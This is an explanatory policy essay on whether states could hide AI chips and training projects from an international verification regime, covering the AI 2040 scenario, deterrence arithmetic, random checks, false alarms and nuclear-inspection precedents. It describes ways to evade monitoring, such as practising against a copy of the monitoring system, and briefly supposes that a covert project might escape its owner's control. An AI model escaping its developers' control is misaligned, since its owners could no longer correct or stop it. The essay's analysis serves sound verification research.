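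One proposed precaution for declared sites is to limit the bandwidth in and out of each small group of chips, for example 128. The group could still send text to customers but could not exchange training updates with other groups fast enough to be useful. This would stop declared chips from secretly joining a distributed run, but it would not affect chips that inspectors had never found.

Running a finished model is much easier to divide among many sites than training one, so a state that had secretly copied an expert-level model could spread out its copies and lose relatively little. The difficulty of distributed training therefore protects less against an automated research workforce than against a hidden training run.

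### The covert project in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, contains the most detailed attempt to estimate what a hidden stock of chips could achieve. AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 and describes its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly monitor almost all AI chips and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

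Under the arrangement described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, auditors work in the chip factories, including those of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and owners move existing chips to data centres that the other side can inspect. Customer records and the size of large sites would let the two governments trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A state that hid the remaining 1.5 per cent and trained a military AI on them would need "north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. The author wrote some of the scenario's text, so the account is sympathetic rather than independent.

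In the scenario's own analysis, China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments carried out their plans competently. The scenario assumes a world total of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. At one point the median was 1.5 million, before any allowance for later detection.

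In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 per cent of the world's stock of 200 million. About half of that stock is used for AI research and development, so the declared projects together have about 200 times as many chips for research as the covert one.

How much that slows the covert project depends on how closely research speed follows the number of chips. If speed is proportional to the number of chips, the project needs 200 years to do what the declared projects do in one. If speed rises only with the square root of the number of chips, because researchers soon run short of good ideas to test on extra chips, it needs 14 years. If speed rises with the number of chips to the power 0.3, it needs about five years. The scenario treats compute as a key driver of progress, but someone who thinks a million automated researchers could make most of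 the important discoveries by reasoning, with few experiments, should expect the covert project to finish much sooner.

The authors think inspectors would very likely detect a project of this size, but they give no probability. They are more confident about 2040, because by then they expect better lie detectors and ways to verify AI work without exposing its secrets. Neither was ready in 2026. If a hidden project needs more than ten years, inspectors have many chances to find it.

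### When algorithms reach the covert project

So far we have assumed that the covert project must make its own discoveries. If it also receives every improvement made by the declared projects, it can do more with its fixed stock of chips each year. Suppose that in 2029 a decisive project would need all 100 million chips devoted to AI research. The table shows how long better algorithms would take to reduce that requirement to the size of the hidden stock.

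| Hidden chips | Share of world stock | Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 15 years | 5.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 13 years | 4.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 10 years | 3.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 9 years | 3.3 years | 1.6 years |

How quickly efficiency gains leak to the covert project matters more than how many chips it hides. If efficiency grows threefold a year, hiding 14 times as many chips shortens the project's wait by less than two and a half years. For 500,000 chips to stay inadequate for a decade, the efficiency that reaches the project has to grow by less than 1.7-fold a year, well below the usual estimate of threefold. The number of chips a decisive project would need in 2029 is also a guess. If it were only 10 million, the covert project's 500,000 chips would be enough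 after 2.7 years of threefold growth.

Plan A makes all AI research public, which gives the covert project the declared projects' algorithms. It tries to make this tolerable by holding back algorithmic progress and letting capabilities grow mainly through more chips, because ideas spread to hidden projects and chips do not. The hidden share of the world's chips also shrinks as long as the declared stock keeps growing. If the world's stock grew 2.25-fold a year, a hidden share of 0.25 per cent would fall to 0.05 per cent in two years.

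The compute reply is weakest against a discovery that the declared projects have agreed not to look for. In the online debate about AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic argued that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. He wanted legal limits on sharing such work, and American and Chinese officials stationed permanently in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then know the algorithm, and each could run it in secret. Publication would give it to many more people, so neither restricting the algorithm nor publishing it solves the problem once it exists.

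A third participant doubted that small laboratories would find anything of the kind, because he thought that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give that view some support. But a project with 500,000 chips is not small by the standards of those experiments, and it could look for the forbidden methods while its rivals held back.

The planned pause would help a hidden project. From the mid-2030s, the declared AI systems would stay at about the level of the best human experts for up to ten years, while a hidden project could keep improving. The plan relies on any such project having been found by then. Limiting the number of chips instead of the algorithms would create a different problem, because hidden chips would make up a larger share of the total. 500,000 hidden chips are 0.25 per cent of 200 million but 10 per cent of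 five million.

Hidden chips could also help a state if the agreement fails, even if its covert project has not won by then. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the analysis behind Plan A gives the deal about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. In that event, Plan A relies on what AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the chips that the other has added under the deal. Neither side could target chips it had never found. If the destruction left a state with a million declared chips, a hidden reserve of 500,000 would increase its stock by half. A government therefore has reason to keep a reserve even if it never expects to build superintelligence in secret.

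## Whether a chance of detection is enough to deter

The second reply to the sceptic is that deterrence can work without proof that a state has no hidden chips. Inspectors will probably never be able to provide that proof, so the sceptic is right if deterrence requires it. But a threat deters by changing what a potential cheat expects, and a government may drop a secret project because rivals will probably detect it, even if they might not. Certificates would then not have to prove that anyone was innocent, as long as the system behind them made cheating not worth the risk.

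### What nuclear inspectors promise

Nuclear safeguards already rely on the risk of detection to deter. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* is the model for the agency's agreements with states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under paragraph 28, safeguards aim to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time, and to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection".

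In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA says it cannot provide absolute assurance and aims for credible assurance instead. It expects better detection to deter more, but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". It does quantify detection, using the high and low planning levels of 90 and 20 per cent mentioned earlier.

The model agreement does not require proof of guilt either. Inspectors report how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. If the agency cannot verify that nothing has been diverted, its Board of Governors can report the state to the UN Security Council. The Board must first consider how much assurance the checks have provided and give the state every reasonable chance to supply more.

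IAEA member states have disagreed about how much deterrence matters. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, observed that many of them were putting more emphasis on assurance that nothing had been diverted. One IAEA paper compares the agency to an auditor and says the deterrent is relevant in very few cases, if any. Deterrence would matter more under MAIM, which assumes that a great power might well bid for dominance if it expected to succeed.

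### The point at which cheating stops paying

Let *p* be the chance that rivals catch a cheat in time to stop it. If they do, the cheat ends up worse off by L than if it had complied. If they don't, it ends up better off by G. The threat deters a cheat who weighs these outcomes by their probabilities if the expected loss exceeds the expected gain:

**pL > (1 − p)G**

Adding pG to both sides gives p(G + L) > G, so the condition is

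**p > G / (G + L)**

The chance of detection has to exceed 50 per cent if the gain equals the loss, and 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the loss.

| Gain from success, compared with the loss from being caught | Chance of detection must exceed |
|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |
| 999 times as large | 99.9% |

The IAEA's low level of detection would therefore deter a state only if its loss from being caught were more than four times the gain it hoped for. The high level would deter any state whose hoped-for gain was less than nine times its loss. The sceptic is right to demand near certainty only when the gain is vastly larger than the loss.

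The value of *p* depends on whether inspectors find a project, whether the rivals then act, and whether their sabotage succeeds. If the chances of these steps are 90, 50 and 50 per cent, *p* is only 22.5 per cent. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that rivals would act or that sabotage would succeed. The threat of retaliation may deter the rivals, and a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Better inspections would raise only the chance of detection.

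Deterrence depends on the cheat's own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. Wildeford and Delaney warn that the United States might mistake a Chinese threat for a bluff. In that case, a real 90 per cent chance of sabotage would deter no better than an empty threat.

Cankaya uses a very similar condition in his design for monitoring AI chips. He takes it from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied the "covert adversary", an opponent who is willing to cheat but wants to stay hidden. According to Cankaya, their result is that the threat of detection deters such an opponent when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain.

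A covert cheat must stay hidden from every detection method, so verifiers can combine several mediocre ones. If three independent methods have a 50, 40 and 30 per cent chance of catching a project, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 per cent, so the chance that at least one catches it is 79 per cent.

The model stops applying once a state no longer minds being caught. A government that expects a decisive advantage within a month may accept discovery if its rivals cannot respond before then. Cankaya's assumption is therefore safest early in a project, when a cheating state still has to protect the project for months or years.

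### How random checks add up

A relatively small number of random checks can give a high chance of detection. By the sampling formula given earlier, if a site has falsified 0.1 per cent of the records of its chips' work, 3,000 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

Combining this with the deterrence condition gives the number of checks that would deter a cheat who falsified 0.1 per cent of the records, assuming that every detection led to the full penalty:

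| Gain compared with loss | Detection needed | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 693 |
| 9 times | 90% | 2,302 |
| 99 times | 99% | 4,603 |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 6,905 |

If the prize were roughly ten times larger, a verifier would need only about 2,300 more checks to deter cheating. Because computers would do the checking, the verifier could run enough checks even if the prize were hundreds of times larger than the penalty.

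A careful cheater would falsify fewer records. If only 0.01 per cent are false, 3,000 checks have a 26 per cent chance of finding one, and the verifier needs about 30,000 checks to get back to 95 per cent. But a smaller fraud usually gains less, so a lower chance of detection can deter it. Cankaya aims to make any evasion either very likely to be caught or too small to matter.

A flaw that affects every check is more dangerous. Cankaya points out that a state could build a copy of the monitoring system and practise against it in secret, attacking the real one only after finding a reliable method. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the state has found a way to fool every check. The chance of detection then can't exceed 95 per cent, whether the verifier makes 3,000 checks or 3 million, and the threat won't deter a state that would gain more than 19 times as much by escaping detection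 as it would lose if caught. Cankaya relies on separate layers of defence, all of which an attacker would have to defeat at once on every attempt.

The calculation also assumes that the forbidden work appears somewhere in the records. Work on hidden chips would not, so *p* depends on informers, intelligence and purchase records, and checking a few thousand more samples cannot raise it to 99.9 per cent.

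### When the prize is lasting dominance

The condition is hardest to meet in the case that advocates of MAIM fear, where a superintelligence lets one state dominate all others permanently. G may then be enormous, and as G grows while L stays the same, the required chance of detection approaches 100 per cent. MIRI makes the same point without the formula, arguing that the prospect of delay is unlikely to stop a government that believes it could win permanent security, or that a rival is about to win it, because its motive to continue is so strong.

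That supports the sceptic, but G is smaller than the value of dominance, because an undetected project might fail or escape its owner's control. Suppose dominance is worth nine times the loss from being caught, but an undetected project has a one in four chance of achieving it and otherwise gains nothing. G is then 2.25 times the loss, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 90 to 69 per cent. If failure could also bring disaster on the cheat, the required chance would be lower still.

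Even a successful project might not bring dominance. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that a nuclear power could keep its command systems off outside networks, and that attempts to disable its whole arsenal by other means would probably not succeed completely, potentially leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney add that progress might come without a sudden jump, or that a rival might steal the leading model and keep up.

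Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to advance in many steps and at different speeds in different fields. A scientific discovery would still need validation and a new product would still need a factory, so a lead in AI could take years to become a lead in power. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research could turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals cannot overcome. They disagree partly about how fast AI would improve by doing its own research, and there is still little evidence on that.

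A government's decision depends more on what it believes it would gain than on what it would actually gain. Leaders who wrongly think that superintelligence guarantees victory will behave as if G were enormous. MIRI suggests that fear or ambition could make them accept unusual risks, but also notes that states are often averse to risk. A cautious government might refuse a gamble that is worth taking under the formula, because it cares more about keeping what it has than about an equally large gain. The formula can therefore overstate or understate the chance of detection needed to deter.

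G also includes the value of not being beaten. One reason to start a secret project is the suspicion that a rival already has one, and a credible certificate reduces that suspicion. The IAEA makes this argument about nuclear weapons, saying that distrust between states could itself be a motive to acquire them. Suppose the prize is worth eight units for its own sake, fear of a rival's secret project adds another eight, and being caught means losing four. Deterrence then requires an 80 per cent chance of detection. If certificates remove the fear, the required chance falls to 67 per cent without any improvement in the inspectors' ability to detect projects.

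A government can also lower its rivals' G by making itself harder to dominate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that the United States could ride out the transition without trying to halt anyone's progress. Mazarr's version adds stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and formal promises between rivals not to attack each other's AI projects.

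Some of these measures would make certification harder. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of a country's AI systems to protect them from attack, but inspectors need to know where the chips are, and MAIM requires projects to remain vulnerable. Hardening power stations and hospitals would reduce what a rival could gain, and it would not make certification harder.

### When being caught costs nothing extra

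In their RAND critique of MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question whether the penalty for being caught would deter a state. They argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage. If the two outcomes are essentially equally bad, the state may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

Since L measures how much worse off a caught cheat is than a state that complied, L is then close to zero. With L at exactly zero, the condition becomes

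**0 > (1 − p)G**

No chance of detection below 100 per cent satisfies this. Even a tiny hope of success makes cheating worthwhile, however good the inspectors are.

The problem gets worse if sabotage only delays a project, as MIRI expects. Developers can undo damage to a training run by going back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the exercises on AI rivalry that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing more slowly.

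A caught cheat may therefore still succeed later, and the value of that chance must be subtracted from its loss, L. Suppose success is worth 10 units, being caught would otherwise mean a loss of 3, and a sabotaged project still has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. That chance is worth 2 units, so L falls to 1, and the probability of detection needed for deterrence rises from 77 to 91 per cent. If the chance of eventual success is 30 per cent, L is zero and only certain detection is enough.

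MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which adds costs that outweigh the benefits of success. Sabotaging an AI project is denial. If sabotage cannot come close to guaranteeing that the project fails, the deterrer has to add punishment. That could mean attacking other AI sites or assets outside AI, with a much greater risk of war.

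However, the RAND comparison assumes that a compliant state must give up its whole AI programme. Under certificates, it would give up only the destabilizing part and keep its commercial models, medical research and supply of chips. A state caught cheating could lose access to all of these, so L need not be near zero. If the forbidden project is worth 10 units and the permitted programme 5, a state that loses both when caught has an L of 5, and deterrence requires a 67 per cent chance of detection.

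One of the better arguments for certification is that it gives a state something to lose, but that deters cheating only if rivals are willing to take it away. Attacking a cheating state's harmless data centres would repeat the indiscriminate threat that certificates are supposed to replace. Suspending chip sales or market access would be easier to justify, but would do less harm to a state that makes its own chips and can sell to its own population.

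Mazarr also doubts that the threat is believable. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that a state which reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that present data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that their supply chains are fragile enough for a great power to block for months or years. Rivals might not need to destroy hundreds of sites if stopping the largest few halted the project, but a covert project spread over small sites would have no such large sites to target.

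### Escalation, delay and ambiguity

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the RAND objection in several ways, each of which changes a different part of the calculation. In a starting case where success is worth 10 units and being caught means a loss of 1, the chance of detection has to exceed 91 per cent to deter.

Their main answer is that the penalties grow as rivals climb the escalation ladder. The developer would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, even if the worst attacks never came. If the penalties and this spending raised L from 1 to 5, the required chance of detection would fall to 67 per cent. A developer that ignored every demand would also reveal its intentions, which would raise *p* by making the rivals more willing to act.

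Delay can lower G. Money spent on defence can't be spent on research, and rivals can use the extra time to catch up or prepare. If that halved G to 5, with L at 5, the chance of detection would have to exceed only 50 per cent. But this works only if the rivals use the time well. A delay that leaves the eventual prize intact deters much less, and the chance of winning later still reduces L.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful without deterring everyone. It might push a determined state towards less dangerous research methods, or delay superintelligence for a few years until states had a more verifiable system. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it sets a lower aim than the formula, and achieving that aim would not let anyone rely on a certificate to show that a rival had stopped.

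Ambiguity affects the cheat's estimates of *p* and L. A state that does not know exactly what will provoke sabotage may stay well short of the limit. As evidence, Hendrycks and Khoja cite statements by American generals that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

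Wildeford and Delaney use the same nuclear policy to support the opposite conclusion. China would risk a nuclear response if it sabotaged an American AI project by cyberattack, because the policy leaves that response open. The ambiguity that protects the power grid could therefore protect the AI project too, and a developer that expected China to hesitate would lower its estimate of *p*.

A vague limit also makes certificates less useful. A developer obtains a certificate to know that its project is safe from attack, so it gains little if rivals reserve the right to attack certified projects anyway. Governments could define the permitted activity exactly and stay vague about how they would respond to violations. That would keep cheats unsure of the consequences without making compliant developers guess whether their projects are safe.

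| Reply | Change to the calculation | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating costs | Raises L, and perhaps *p* | Rivals fear retaliation |
| Delay | Lowers G | The prize is just as large when it arrives |
| Deliberate ambiguity | May raise the cheat's estimates of *p* and L | The cheat thinks the threat is a bluff |

### When most alarms are false

So far the monitoring system has made only one kind of mistake, which is to miss a cheat. It will also accuse sites that have done nothing wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 sites and exactly one violates the agreement. The system detects a violation 90 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm at 1 per cent of compliant sites. In an average round of checks, it produces these results:

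| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The violating site | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The 999 compliant sites | 9.99 | 989.01 |

Of the 10.89 alarms expected in a round, only 0.9, or about 8 per cent, are correct. A government that attacked whenever an alarm sounded would therefore hit a harmless site in 11 cases out of 12. With ten violators among the 1,000 sites, 48 per cent of alarms would be correct. So the better the system deters, the less likely each alarm is to be correct, because there are fewer violators to detect.

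This weakens the threat, since rivals know that a sensible government would hesitate. If it acted on only one alarm in ten, the 90 per cent detection rate would give a cheat a 9 per cent chance of punishment. That would deter cheating only if the loss from punishment were more than ten times the gain from cheating.

Acting on every alarm would be worse, because compliant states would suffer too. Let *f* be the chance that rivals wrongly punish a state that has complied. Complying now has an expected cost of fL, and the condition becomes

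**(p − f)L > (1 − p)G**

A state with 100 compliant sites has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in each round. If rivals punished the whole state for any alarm, *f* would be 63 per cent, and even when G equals L, the chance of detection would have to exceed 82 per cent, instead of 50 per cent, to deter cheating. If *f* reached *p*, the threat would give no reason to comply, since an honest state would be as likely to be punished as one that cheated.

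The obvious remedy is to check again before acting. The next table assumes that every check has the same error rates and that errors are independent between checks.

| Checks that must all raise an alarm | Chance of catching the violator | Chance that an accused site is guilty | Largest gain deterred, if rivals always act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 8% | 9 times the loss |
| Two | 81% | 89% | 4.3 times |
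| Three | 73% | 99.9% | 2.7 times |

Requiring a second check to confirm an alarm means missing some real violations, but it makes the threat of punishment far more believable. If the government that acted on one alarm in ten would act on nine in ten confirmed alarms, the cheat's chance of punishment rises from 9 to 73 per cent. But each check lengthens the response, which has to fit within the breakout time. The checks also have to work differently, because if a software fault caused the first alarm, running the same software again will probably cause a second.

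Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. Governments could use early alarms only to demand access, and resort to sabotage only after the investigation he proposes has traced an anomaly to malice.

A cheat might create false alarms to exhaust the inspectors. Rehman's essay for the Modern War Institute describes AI that could insert fake images into satellite feeds or give false inputs to automated detection systems. Error rates might therefore be much lower in a peacetime test than in a crisis, when someone is trying to cause errors.

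Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Requiring confirmation would make that less likely, but only if both governments believe they have time to wait for it. Whether they have time depends on the speed of an intelligence recursion.

### How much detection is enough

Even if the parties knew every error rate, they would still have to decide which risks to accept. Daley illustrates this with the 1963 negotiations for a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so some suspicious tremors would have needed an on-site inspection. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

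Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 unexplained tremors occurred in a year and five were secret tests. If inspectors chose tremors at random and always recognised a test, three visits would have a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 31 per cent chance. Three visits would deter a government that stood to lose more if caught than about six times what it could gain if undetected. With seven visits, that ratio would fall to 2.2. A seismologist could calculate the chances of detection, but not how much Khrushchev wanted another bomb or feared exposure.

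Daley says both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

In the 1980s the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze considered verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. This standard is weaker than proof of innocence, since small violations can go unnoticed. It suits MAIM well, because a deterrence regime exists to prevent a decisive advantage and can survive a good deal of minor cheating.

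To apply the standard to AI, the parties must decide what counts as significant. The account that left 3 per cent of chip-hours unexplained on a 10,000-chip cluster would be adequate if they feared a secret rival to GPT-5, but not if they wanted to enforce MIRI's proposed ban on training above 10^24 FLOP.

Daley says they would also have to settle how quickly and with what probability monitors must find an undeclared run, how to count a run divided among several sites, and when better algorithms have made the limit obsolete. Cankaya leaves the same question open in his draft and asks readers how much covert evasion would matter.

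Opponents of an agreement can exploit this uncertainty. During the test-ban debate, they pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on geology, construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents assumed the conditions that made evasion easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to use the same tactic, citing each hypothetical evasion as a reason to call the whole agreement unverifiable.

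His remedy is to agree on the threats before testing the system against them, have the tests independently replicated, and state the margins of error. A critic could still argue that a 5 per cent chance of evasion was too high, but would find it harder to claim that the chance was unknown.

### Why more access can make agreement harder

If the chance of detection is too low, giving inspectors more access could raise it, but access also reveals secrets. Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to show compliance can also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war.

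The problem is worst where forbidden and permitted work happen in the same place. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise from a distance. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who looks closely enough to tell which will probably learn commercial secrets. Daley puts AI data centres between these cases. They are large industrial sites, but one cluster may serve customers, medical researchers and an intelligence agency. Records of its chips could show how fast a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

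Better AI systems can spot forbidden training runs, but they can also work out a laboratory's plans by combining harmless-looking reports with satellite images, job advertisements and purchase records. The laboratory's owner has to consider what a rival might learn from stored data ten years from now, using tools that do not exist yet.

Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying makes a state restrict access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Politicians on the other side cite that doubt to demand more access, and this increases the fear of spying. A technical improvement in monitoring can therefore make agreement less likely. More access raises *p* in the formula but also makes taking part riskier, and a state that finds the risk too high will stay out of the agreement.

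Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability to slow this loop. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Cankaya's design has a similar aim and gives the verifier only hashes and short verdicts from random samples. If the design worked, taking more samples could improve detection while disclosing very little more. Daley cites research that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but regards filterability against a hostile state as conjecture. Even a perfect filter would not limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

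A state must also want the agreement. Daley thinks mutual monitoring is most plausible when neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent. If a large lead brings lasting dominance, the state that is behind will welcome early warning of its rival's progress, but the leader has little reason to provide it. A very large G therefore makes the likely winner less willing to admit inspectors, as well as raising the chance of detection needed to deter cheating.

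Daley recommends joint technical tests before governments settle their treaty positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises in which laboratories, chip makers and security experts tried to defeat a monitoring system. These exercises could measure how often the system missed a violation, how often it wrongly flagged a compliant site and how much confidential information it leaked. Each government would still have to guess how much the other valued winning and what it feared losing.
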